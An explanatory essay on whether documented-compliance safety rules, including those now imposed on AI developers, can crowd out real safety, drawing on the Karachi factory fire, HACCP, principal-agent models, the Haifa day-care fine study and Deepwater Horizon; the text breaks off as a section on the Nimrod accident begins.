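# Can compliance with AI safety rules crowd out safety?

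## What does it mean to say that compliance crowds out safety?

Safety regulations are laws meant to limit the harm that firms do to workers, customers and the public. Many require a firm to write a risk plan, keep records, run a prescribed test or hire an outside auditor, and an official then checks that the paperwork exists and is in order. Lawmakers have recently begun to impose such duties on companies that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Critics' most serious complaint is that a firm busy complying with a rule may end up doing less for safety than it would have done with no rule at all, an effect known as crowding out.

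A garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, passed its audit and remained dangerous. On August 20, 2012, the Italian company RINA certified the factory, Ali Enterprises, under SA8000, a private labour standard. On September 11, a fire there killed nearly 300 workers, according to *Q & A* (2012) by Social Accountability International, the body behind the standard. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) gives a toll of over 250. Two inspectors had visited and found that the factory met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety, Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*. Many of the dead had been behind locked exit doors, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*. A man who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights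 group, that the factory had fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came.

SA8000 is a private standard, but firms satisfy it the way they satisfy many government rules, largely by producing the right records and passing an audit. Any rule of this type is a documented-compliance rule, and compliance means having produced what the rule requires. Safety, by contrast, means low expected harm, which depends on how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Compliance and safety can rise together, and the people who write such rules hope they will.

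Moral hazard is one possible cause of crowding out. It means taking more risk, or less care, because someone else bears part of the loss, as when a firm with generous fire insurance stops maintaining its sprinklers. Compliance could also crowd out safety at a firm that bears all its own losses, for instance because its safety engineers now spend their week filling out forms.

### Three claims about a rule

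People who say a safety rule "doesn't work" can mean different things. Let R₁ be the risk a firm poses under the rule, and R₀ the risk the same firm would have posed over the same period if the rule had never existed.

| Claim | In symbols | What repeal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Paper compliance: the firm meets the requirement and the risk stays where it was | R₁ ≈ R₀ | Save the paperwork and leave the risk unchanged |
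| Excessive cost: the rule reduces risk, at a price higher than the reduction is worth | R₁ < R₀ | Save money and raise the risk |
| Crowding out: the rule causes less real safety effort | R₁ > R₀ | Lower the risk |

The last column gives the practical reason for keeping these claims apart. A legislator who learns that auditors are signing off on fictions may conclude that repeal would do no harm. That conclusion is wrong if the rule was still doing a little good. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) use "effectiveness" only for a rule's impact on its social goal, and they point out that an effective rule may still impose costs greater than its benefits.

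The claims also need different evidence. An investigator can often establish paper compliance by looking at a single firm, for example by pointing to its certificate and its locked doors. The stronger claim that the rule changed nothing requires an estimate of R₀. A claim of excessive cost sometimes doesn't, because if compliance costs an industry more than all the harm the industry does, the rule isn't worth its cost even if it eliminates that harm. In most cases the difference is less extreme, and an estimate is needed. *Understanding Regulatory Innovation* (2017), a review of policies that require agencies to remove old rules when they add new ones, found that even claimed cost savings are hard to assess, because it is difficult to say what costs would have been otherwise.

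Crowding out is the one claim that always requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rules, so inspecting a factory, however thoroughly, cannot establish it. People have made this claim about the Karachi factory fire. *Pakistan*, an article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre eight years after the fire, contains the argument that once the factory held a certificate, neither its owners nor their main client, the German retailer KiK, had an incentive to improve it. That may be true, and KiK's statement in the Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* lends it some support, since the company said it had placed its orders in good faith on the strength of the audits. But KiK also said that a third party had audited the factory four times, until no fire-safety findings remained. If those audits fixed anything, the factory would have been worse without them. The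 fire is strong evidence of paper compliance but very weak evidence of crowding out, because we would need to know what KiK and the owners would have done with no certificates to rely on. KiK might have sent its own engineers, or it might have placed the same orders and asked nothing.

### Where a comparison could come from

Nobody observes R₀ directly, so researchers have to estimate it from other firms, and there are a few standard ways to do this.

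In a randomised trial, the regulator randomly chooses which firms the rule covers or which it inspects. The groups differ only by chance, so a later difference in accidents that is too large to be luck must come from the rule. This is the most convincing design, but it needs many firms and fairly frequent harm, so a trial among the few companies that train the most capable AI models would reveal very little.

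A before-and-after comparison with a control group uses firms that the rule happens not to reach, such as those in a neighbouring state. The researcher takes the change in risk among the regulated firms and subtracts the change among the others:

effect of the rule = (after − before, regulated firms) − (after − before, unregulated firms)

If the numbers measure harm, a positive result would indicate crowding out. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

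The subtraction matters a good deal in practice. Massachusetts's Toxic Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study that use and write a plan for reducing it. The state credits the law with at least part of a 41% fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999 and an 87% fall in toxic emissions, which beat the national average. Coglianese and Lazer note that many other New England states also beat the national average without comparable laws. Some of the apparent effect is therefore due to the region or the decade. The same paper reports that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, during which two federal agencies introduced accident-prevention rules. The first of those rules dates from 1992, so half of the period had passed before any firm had to comply.

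The remaining design uses a threshold, such as a law that covers only firms above a certain size. Firms just above the threshold should be similar to firms just below it in most respects except the rule, so a jump in risk at the threshold suggests that the rule caused it. AI laws usually set the threshold by the computing power that a developer uses in training. The comparison fails if firms can choose which side they are on, for example by deliberately staying small.

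All of these designs work poorly for rare disasters. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study of pipelines and offshore oil and gas, acknowledges that a rule may make a catastrophe less likely without anyone being able to prove it from data. It suggests that regulators instead track near misses and other warning signs, but acknowledges that these may not correspond closely enough to the risk of a major accident to serve as legal targets. Offshore, for example, preventing ordinary workplace injuries may do little to change the conditions that lead to an explosion.

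This difficulty makes it hard for a regulator to show that its rule prevented a disaster, and for a critic to show that the rule made one more likely. In some fields, too little evaluation research has made the problem worse. Coglianese and Bennear (2005), in *Program Evaluation of Environmental Policies*, found less of this research on environmental policy than on medicine, education or transport safety.

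### Techniques, results and plans

How easily a firm can comply on paper depends on what the rule requires. Coglianese and Lazer sort safety rules by whether they target a firm's planning, its actions or the results. A technology-based rule prescribes the action, such as using a particular device or procedure. A performance-based rule sets the result and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan by identifying its own hazards, writing procedures to control them, training its staff and checking its own work.

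American pipeline regulation contains all of these, in examples that the National Academies describe. Steel pipe corrodes from outside in a way that engineers understand well, so operators must fit cathodic protection, a low-voltage current that prevents the corrosion. That is a prescribed technique. Pipes also split under too much pressure, and here the regulator supplies a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the designer choose the steel, the wall thickness and the method of fabrication. But people also hit pipelines with excavators and ploughs, and the danger depends on whether the pipe runs under a suburb or a wheat field. For this the regulator requires each operator to write a damage-prevention programme to suit its own route. (The National Academies add a further category to the scheme, a general duty to avoid harm, with liability for breaking it.)

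Two conditions largely determine which type is practical. If the regulator can measure the result cheaply, it can set a target. If the firms are similar to one another and their technology changes slowly, it can find a good technique once and prescribe it for everybody. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for required planning when neither condition holds, because firms know their own hazards better than any official does.

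Food safety was one such case. Inspectors could not see or smell microbes in meat, and perishable products sometimes had to leave the plant before laboratory results came back. No two juice processors used the same ingredients, methods and buildings. American regulators therefore adopted a planning system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Under HACCP, each plant identifies its hazards, picks the production steps where it can remove or reduce them, sets limits for those steps and keeps records.

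Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI regulators are in the same position. Models differ in their design and training data, developers keep changing them, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list. Prescribing a technique is therefore risky. In their example, a ban on racial variables does not stop a model from learning to discriminate by postcode, and it may prevent the developer from finding out that the model is doing so. Such a rule could leave people worse off than no rule, so planning requirements are not the only kind of regulation that can backfire. Requiring results works little better, because the harmful outputs are too numerous, too hard to define or too hard for an outsider to monitor. Coglianese and Crum allow exceptions for narrow products such as AI braking systems, which regulators can put through the same test as any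 other brake. For the rest they recommend mandatory planning, with documentation, adversarial testing and audits, and they expect some firms to "go through the motions" unless a regulator keeps watching.

A regulator requires firms to plan because it cannot specify the right action or measure the outcome. But it would need to do both to tell a good plan from a merely well-written one, as Coglianese and Lazer say in their conclusion. The early years of HACCP support this. The Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year, and in about half of its visits the relevant production line was not running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had staff on site continuously at meat and poultry plants, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants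 in depth, it found significant violations in 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete.

Salmonella in the department's meat samples nevertheless fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after HACCP came in. There was no control group, so the rule may not account for the whole drop. Still, Salmonella fell even though the paperwork was bad, so paperwork seems as poor a guide to safety here as it was in Karachi. Later research is also fairly favorable to planning rules. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and less foodborne illness after HACCP.

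Crowding out is nonetheless possible under this kind of rule, and Coglianese and Lazer give a small numerical example. A firm considering a study of its own hazards sees a 10% chance of discovering an improvement worth $1 million to itself. The study's expected value is $100,000, so the firm goes ahead if it costs less than that. The government then requires firms to carry out any worthwhile measures their studies reveal, but leaves the studies voluntary. The firm sees a further 10% chance of finding something that helps only the public and would cost the firm $2 million. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, so the firm does not do the study, and the public loses an improvement it would have had without the rule. An AI developer that had to act on any danger it found, but was free not to search, would make the same calculation. Requiring the study as well solves this problem, but the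 firm then has a reason to study badly or hide what it finds, which brings back paper compliance.

Two older maxims describe the general problem. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort the activity it was meant to track. Goodhart's law is enough to predict paper compliance, where the audit score rises but no longer reflects conditions in the factory. Only the second half of Campbell's law, the distortion of the activity itself, comes close to predicting crowding out, and even a distorted activity may be safer than what the firm would have done without the rules.

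## Why might a firm do less for safety once it has complied?

A rule can crowd out safety only at a firm that was already doing some safety work voluntarily. Most firms are, because an accident can mean lawsuits, lost customers and a wrecked plant, and because few managers want to hurt people. A rule gives the firm another motive, to satisfy the inspector. Crowding out happens if this new motive draws effort away from other safety work or weakens the firm's older reasons for doing it.

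### Effort moves to what the regulator can see

The usual model of displaced effort began as a theory of pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered an employer whose workers have several tasks, some easy to measure and others hard. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both could be right, because a bonus affects how people divide their effort as well as how hard they work.

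A firm under a documented-compliance rule is in a similar position. Let d be its documented safety effort, such as filling in hazard logs, running the prescribed tests and preparing for audits. Let u be its undocumented effort, such as an engineer spending an afternoon on a reading that looked odd. Suppose that the two together cost the firm

cost = (d² + u²)/2 + kdu

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. k measures how much the two kinds of work compete for the same people and hours. If k is positive, doing more of one makes the other more expensive.

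The firm gains b_d for each unit of documented effort, mainly because it avoids penalties. It gains b_u for each unit of undocumented effort, and this covers every other reason to be safe, including fear of lawsuits, reputation and conscience. It adds effort of each kind until the last unit costs exactly what it brings in:

d + ku = b_d

u + kd = b_u

For any k between 0 and 1, the solution is

d = (b_d − k·b_u)/(1 − k²)

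u = (b_u − k·b_d)/(1 − k²)

The minus sign in the last line represents the displacement, because a higher reward for documents reduces undocumented work. To see how much this matters, let k = 0.5 and let safety be a weighted sum of the two efforts. Suppose the regulator raises b_d from 1 to 1.5 while b_u stays at 1.

| | Documented effort d | Undocumented effort u | Safety, with weights 0.2 on d and 0.8 on u | Safety, with equal weights |
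|---|---|---|---|---|
| b_d = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| b_d = 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The firm behaves the same way in the last two columns, and its total effort rises in both. But if most of its safety comes from unrecorded work, the rule makes the firm more dangerous.

The general condition follows from the solution. When b_d rises by one unit, d rises by 1/(1 − k²) and u falls by k/(1 − k²). Write w_d and w_u for the weights. Safety then changes by

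(w_d − k·w_u)/(1 − k²)

The denominator is positive, so safety falls exactly when w_d is less than k times w_u. In the first case above, safety falls because 0.2 is less than 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With equal weights, safety rises because 0.5 is more than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If k = 0, u equals b_u whatever the regulator does to b_d, so the rule displaces nothing.

The condition is fairly demanding. Because k is below 1, the firm always gives up less undocumented effort than it gains in documented effort. Displacement can therefore do net harm only if a unit of documented work does less for safety than a unit of undocumented work. With k = 0.5, it has to do less than half as much. A critic who shows that paperwork takes time away from engineering establishes that k is positive, but must also show that documented work is sufficiently less effective.

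Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same condition from the employer's side. In their version, the teacher does some unmeasured work without a bonus for it, and they ask how large the bonus for the measured work should be. If the measured work matters too little relative to the work it displaces (w_d < k·w_u in the notation here), the best bonus is zero or even negative. This holds even if the test is perfectly accurate, so measuring the documented part better would not solve the problem.

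Their most extreme case is a builder renovating a house. Late completion is common and frustrating, yet home-renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. In the model, the builder doesn't care how he divides his hours between punctuality and things like attention to detail, which are essential to the job but can't be measured (k = 1). Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then makes him devote all his attention to it, so the best contract has no bonus. Commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check quality, and their contracts often do reward timely completion.

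At a real firm, k depends largely on who does the work. If the same few engineers write the reports and look for the faults, k is high. If the firm can hire more people to write the reports, k is closer to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. k can also be negative, because writing a hazard analysis may teach engineers things about their plant that make other faults easier to find. At k = −0.5, the same increase in b_d raises undocumented effort from 2 to 2.33. Supporters of planning rules such as HACCP are in effect assuming that k is negative, or at least small.

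A rule can also displace only so much effort. In the example with k = 0.5, undocumented effort reaches zero when b_d reaches 2. Beyond that point, more pressure increases documented work without displacing anything, so safety starts to rise again. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, however, b_d has to exceed 3.3 before the firm is as safe as it was at the start. Only firms with their own reason to be careful can become less safe under a rule. A firm without one (b_u = 0) does no undocumented work that a rule could displace, so even a crude rule makes it safer.

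This shows only that crowding out is possible. Predicting it would require estimates of k and the weights. The weight on undocumented effort is especially hard to estimate because nobody records that effort.

### Compliance as a shield against lawsuits

In the example, b_u stayed fixed while the regulator changed b_d. But fear of lawsuits is a large part of b_u at many firms, and having complied with a rule can reduce that fear.

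A regulator tells a firm what to do before any harm occurs, while a court makes the firm pay for harm afterwards and leaves it to decide how much care is worth taking. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four considerations that determine which works better: whether the firm or the authorities know more about the danger, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. The first usually favours liability, since a firm tends to know its own business best. The next two favour regulation. A company with $10 million in assets has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 billion accident than a $10 million one, and a company whose pollution causes cancer 20 years later may never be sued.

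Shavell formalized these ideas in a companion paper from the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. Regulation alone fails to produce the right level of risk because the regulator lacks perfect information. Liability alone fails because some firms would not be sued or could not pay in full. Using both is therefore generally better.

Under a complete compliance defence, a firm that followed the rule owes nothing for the harm it causes. The threat of lawsuits then gives the firm no financial reason to take any precaution that the regulator did not think of.

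Suppose a plant has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do $50 million of harm. For $200,000 a year, the firm can take a precaution that reduces the chance by one percentage point. The regulator doesn't know about this precaution, but requires a different one, which the firm had overlooked and which reduces the chance by 0.4 points. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm would take its own precaution, because doing so saves it $500,000 a year in expected damages. A firm that expects to pay only $10 million, because it would go bankrupt or might never be sued, would save only $100,000 a year, so it wouldn't take the precaution.

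| | Yearly accident risk, firm that would pay $50 million | Yearly accident risk, firm that would pay $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Rule, with liability still in force | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule, with a complete compliance defence | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The left-hand column shows a clear case of crowding out, since the risk rises from 1.0% to 1.6%. This doesn't depend on compliance diverting staff from other safety work, so it could happen even if the firm had unlimited staff. The rule is a good one and the firm follows it exactly, but the defence causes the whole increase in risk.

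In the right-hand column the defence does no harm, because liability was not restraining that firm anyway. This narrows the argument considerably, because the main reasons for regulating safety, according to Shavell, are that firms cannot pay for the harm they might do or will not be sued for it. In those cases a compliance defence removes little deterrence. The defence is most dangerous when a firm is solvent, its victims can easily trace the harm, and it was taking precautions beyond what the regulator knew to ask for.

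Compliance is also rarely a complete defence. American courts generally treat obedience to a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find that the firm should have done more. The main exceptions arise when federal approval blocks lawsuits under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval blocks many claims about medical devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient's claim over a drug even though the agency had approved its warning label.

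People who favour a broader defence point out that a jury sees one injured plaintiff, while an agency has weighed the harm to that person against the benefit to everyone else. A firm that could lose in court for doing what the agency told it to may withdraw a useful product, or add precautions that cost more than they are worth. Supporters can also argue that immunity gives firms a good incentive to comply, which makes people safer if the required standard is higher than what firms were doing before. In the example, the result would reverse if the regulator learned about the firm's own precaution and required it too.

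The usual reply to the worry about shields is that firms comply partly because they fear liability. In many American states, breaking a safety statute establishes negligence if the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. A firm therefore follows the rule partly to avoid lawsuits it would easily lose. Compliance usually improves the firm's odds in court but doesn't guarantee that it will win, so the firm still has a reason to fix dangers the rule doesn't mention.

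The required documents can increase the pressure on a firm to fix hazards, because a hazard analysis that it wrote and then ignored is excellent evidence against it. But the firm may instead avoid recording the hazard, like the firm in Coglianese and Lazer's example that skips studying its own risks.

### When a fine replaces a sense of duty

A penalty might also weaken conscience, which is another part of b_u. The best-known evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which recorded how often parents came late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parent was late. The contract did not mention any penalty for lateness.

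At the start of the fifth week, six of the centres, which the researchers had picked at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. At the time, a babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The other four never had one. The study's data give these averages:

| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
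|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups roughly doubled at the centres with a fine and fell slightly at those without one. The difference between these changes implies that the fine added about nine late pick-ups a week per centre. This is crowding out in the strict sense, shown with random assignment and a control group, although ten centres is a small sample.

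Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say their data are not enough to choose between them. The first is that the fine changed a norm. Before the fine, parents thought the teacher was doing them a favour and felt they shouldn't take advantage of her. Afterwards they saw a service with a price, which they could buy as often as they liked. The second is that the fine gave parents information. They had not known what would happen if they were late too often, such as whether the centre would expel their child. When the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst consequence was paying 10 shekels.

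The difference matters for applying the result to companies, because a corporation may not have a sense of duty to lose, although its engineers and managers do. But even a purely self-interested firm could respond to information as the second explanation describes. It may be careful when it doesn't know how an agency would react to poor maintenance, and become less careful when the agency publishes a schedule of small fines.

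The last column of the table shows that the parents did not become punctual again in the four weeks after the fine was removed. Repealing a rule that has crowded out safety may therefore not bring the risk back down.

It is unclear how far the result generalises. Gneezy and Rustichini say that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and fines do usually deter. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. This does not quite contradict the day-care result, because the drivers already faced a fine before the increase and the parents had not. But people surveyed about an imaginary day-care centre say that a fine would make them more punctual, so the original effect may be less robust than its fame suggests.

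Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weaken people's moral or social motives and less often strengthen them. "Crowding out" has a broader meaning in this literature than it does when applied to safety. It covers any case in which an incentive weakens a motive, even if the incentive still improves behaviour, but by less than it would if people were purely selfish. Many of the experiments therefore show that a penalty helped less than expected, not that it made behaviour worse.

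One example from a real workplace is the Boston Fire Department, which replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days in December 2001. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick that Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and in the following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. This is an anecdote with no control group, and anger at the commissioner probably explains much of the increase.

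A Norwegian case is closer to safety regulation because the fines fell on organisations. Some hospitals fined the owners of long-term care institutions for delays in taking back patients who no longer needed a hospital bed. *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?* examines a change in the catchment areas of two large hospitals that moved some care providers away from a hospital that used fines. Delays fell for those providers. This is a single natural experiment, but it suggests that fining organisations, too, can worsen the behaviour the fines are meant to discourage.

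Recycling in Sweden shows how uneven crowding out can be. In *Extrinsic rewards and crowding-out of prosocial behaviour*, Wollbrant, Knutsson and Martinsson studied can returns as cans with a one-krona deposit gradually replaced those with a half-krona deposit. As the average refund rose, returns first increased, then fell between about 0.7 and 0.85 kronor, then increased again. The dip was deeper in places with more Green Party voters, which fits the idea that only people who already care have a motive to lose. It was also small, about 1,100 cans a month at an average shop that took in at least 20,000. The refunds were also rewards, which may not work like penalties.

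Other experiments have found conditions in which a penalty strengthens motivation. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task. Those who then didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. When defaulters had to pay the partner a fine, average performance stayed the same, but the more selfish participants did the task more often and the more public-spirited ones did it less. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, so nobody could see it as compensation for the partner, the public-spirited participants complied more than before.

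Regulatory fines resemble the second arrangement, because firms usually pay them to the state. In the day-care study, the fines went to the centre's owner, so its result may overstate the danger for safety rules. Payments from firms to the people they put at risk would be closer to a price.

It also helps if people agree with the rule. In *Deviant or Wrong?* (Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao, 2021), one participant sent money to another, the money was tripled, and the sender could ask for half of it back. In some versions, a recipient who ignored the request lost 5 units, always less than complying would have cost. Neither this weak penalty nor a message that most people in an earlier session thought recipients should return half had an effect on its own. Together they worked when complying cost 6 units, but not when it cost 12. At 12 units, pairing the penalty with a message about what most people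 actually did could make recipients less generous. Follow-up experiments traced this to recipients who found the punishment unjustified.

If the same holds in a workplace, a modest penalty should do no harm when staff can see the point of the requirement and can meet it quickly. A penalty would be more likely to do harm if it enforced expensive paperwork that the engineers consider useless, especially if the regulator defends the paperwork mainly by saying that other firms do it too.

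### Customers and drivers who relax

Even if the firm stays as careful as before, the people who use its products might take less care because they feel better protected, which is called risk compensation. The most famous claim of this kind is in the economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). From the mid-1960s, American regulators required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other protective devices. Peltzman argued that drivers responded by driving more dangerously. In his account, occupants were less likely to die in a crash, but there were more crashes and more pedestrian deaths, and total road deaths did not fall.

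Later research has mostly not supported a complete offset. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found signs that drivers took more risks, but concluded that the devices saved many lives on balance. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) studied American laws requiring seat belt use. They found that belt use reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence of more careless driving.

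Seat belts do make driving safer, so drivers would have to become much more reckless to cancel out the benefit. But a certificate that a firm earns through paperwork alone provides no protection, so safety falls if customers check or inspectors visit even slightly less often because of it.

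## How can safety paperwork displace safety work inside an organisation?

The firm in the models above knowingly neglects safety after comparing costs and penalties. Real organisations often produce useless safety documents without anyone deciding to, and many of the people who write them want very much to prevent accidents.

### Why sincere people produce paper compliance

In their classic paper *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. A factory without a safety department looks negligent even if it has few accidents. But the expected structure often fits the daily work badly, so the organisation keeps the structure and lets the work proceed largely independently of it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.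 This doesn't require anyone to lie. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely, and everyone assumes in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs. A school, for example, checks its teachers' certificates carefully but seldom checks what happens in the classroom.

The article is a theoretical essay with no data, so it can't be used to estimate how common decoupling is. Decoupling also isn't enough to crowd out safety work, because engineers may file a useless form and still look after the plant as they always did. The rule does harm only if the paperwork changes how they do that.

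In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power described how paperwork can displace safety work. During the 1980s and 1990s, Britain extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental protection. Auditors cannot check everything a large organisation does, so they examine its own system of controls. At a chemical plant, this could mean confirming that a procedure for inspecting valves exists and that somebody signed the inspection sheets, without looking at any valves. Power thought such audits could fail in two opposite ways. The organisation may decouple the audit from its other work, for instance by setting up a department whose main job is to deal with auditors. Or the audit may colonise the organisation, as staff come to value whatever leaves a record, and only this second failure could crowd out safety. However, Power was interpreting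 British institutions and did not measure whether harm increased.

Regulators have begun to consider this problem. Comcare, Australia's federal workplace-safety regulator, hosted a session called *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety* about the evidence inspectors rely on when they press firms about management systems in the hope of affecting front-line work.

Courts can make the problem worse if they accept the paperwork as proof. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges had become more likely over time to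 infer fair treatment from the mere presence of these measures.

This is much firmer evidence than an essay, but it concerns what judges wrote, so it doesn't show that discrimination increased. It also comes from outside safety law. If courts treated safety paperwork the same way, the result would resemble the compliance defence discussed earlier, except that firms would largely have written the standard themselves.

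### Safety work and safe work

Safety researchers have found something similar in the jobs of people whose whole purpose is to prevent accidents. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish the activities that an organisation carries out in the name of safety from the actual prevention of injury. They divide the activities into four kinds, which even a hostile blog post, *Smoke screen safety*, sets out clearly:

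| Kind of safety work | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirm that people value safety | A manager opens every meeting with a safety message |
| Demonstrated | Prove safety to outsiders | A binder of evidence for the auditor |
| Administrative | Set rules and follow them | A permit form for work at height |
| Physical | Change the workplace | A guard rail |

Only physical work makes anybody safer directly, though Rae and Provan accept that the other kinds sometimes do so indirectly. But an organisation has other reasons to do them, such as keeping a client or reassuring its board, so it can keep doing them for years even if they prevent no accidents. Rae and Provan present this as a model, which gives a reason to expect useless safety work. Other studies have to establish how much there is.

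*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) followed safety professionals at work and found that they concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work, and that their organisations made physical work difficult for them. Line managers' objectives usually took priority over the professionals' advice, and the professionals often could not say what a given task was meant to achieve. The study shows in detail how they spent their days, but it has no comparison group, so they might have done just as little physical work if no regulator or client had wanted any documents.

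Useless tasks also accumulate. Rae and colleagues (2018) called the result safety clutter. Their definition, quoted in a position paper from the Australian university RMIT, covers procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that "do not contribute to the safety of operational work". According to myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, none of the organisations in the study demanded evidence before adding a safety activity, which made adding one easier than removing one. Managers probably also have an incentive to keep a useless form, because they would have to explain abolishing it if an accident happened soon afterwards, but don't have to justify the hour a week it takes up.

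The podcast notes *What is safety clutter?* list several sources of clutter, including duplicated tasks, rules written for one hazard and then applied to everything, and attempts at simplification that add another layer. In the notes, Rae says that if two activities perform the same function, at least one must be unnecessary. That seems too strong, since a second, independent check can catch what the first one missed. The evidence, again qualitative, makes a good case that clutter exists and is hard to remove, but doesn't measure how many accidents clutter causes or whether the hours spent on it would otherwise have gone to safety.

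### Activity that reassures without informing

Clutter mostly wastes time, but a safety activity can do more damage if it makes people confident while telling them little. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, define probative blindness as confidence in safety out of proportion to what an activity reveals about real problems. They read the official reports on four accidents or dangerous failures and listed the safety activities mentioned. They excluded those that never took place, had already raised the alarm, were not meant to test anything or had no bearing on the accident, then looked for patterns in the rest.

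On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig tested whether the cement in their well was holding. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to zero, where it should have stayed if the cement was sound. It rose repeatedly, which the crew put down to a "bladder effect", in which the surrounding pipe was squeezing the drill pipe. They took the reading from a smaller pipe instead. That pressure stayed low, so they judged that the well had passed, although the pressure in the drill pipe remained high throughout. The well blew out and 11 people died. The control system of the blowout preventer, the device that should have sealed the well, had a 472-page risk assessment that did not consider the way the device eventually failed.

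In another of the cases, the Australian government paid for home insulation in 2009 as an economic stimulus. That February, industry representatives told officials that people had died in New Zealand while installing reflective foil. The officials then held risk workshops, hired consultants and wrote a risk register, which they finalised on April 9. The register left out training, competence and workplace safety. Four installers died over the following year, two of them electrocuted while fastening foil with metal staples. Rae and Alexander conclude that the risk assessment destroyed knowledge the officials already had. If so, this is a plausible case of crowding out, although a busy department might have forgotten the warning even without a register.

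Rae and Alexander suggest several causes, including a strong prior belief that the system is safe and a shift of purpose from safety to compliance. The shift is tempting because it is much easier to show that an activity took place than that it made anything safer. On the Deepwater Horizon, a team standing by to examine the cement by another method went back to shore because a decision tree prepared in advance did not require its services.

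They offer these causes as "cautious hypotheses", which is about right. They chose four well-documented failures and took the investigators' causal claims at face value, so they cannot say how often similar activities work. They also identify blindness by looking for activities that left the organisation's beliefs unchanged, but a thorough inspection of a sound aircraft does that too, and may look the same as a blind one until something breaks.

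### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, RAF Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

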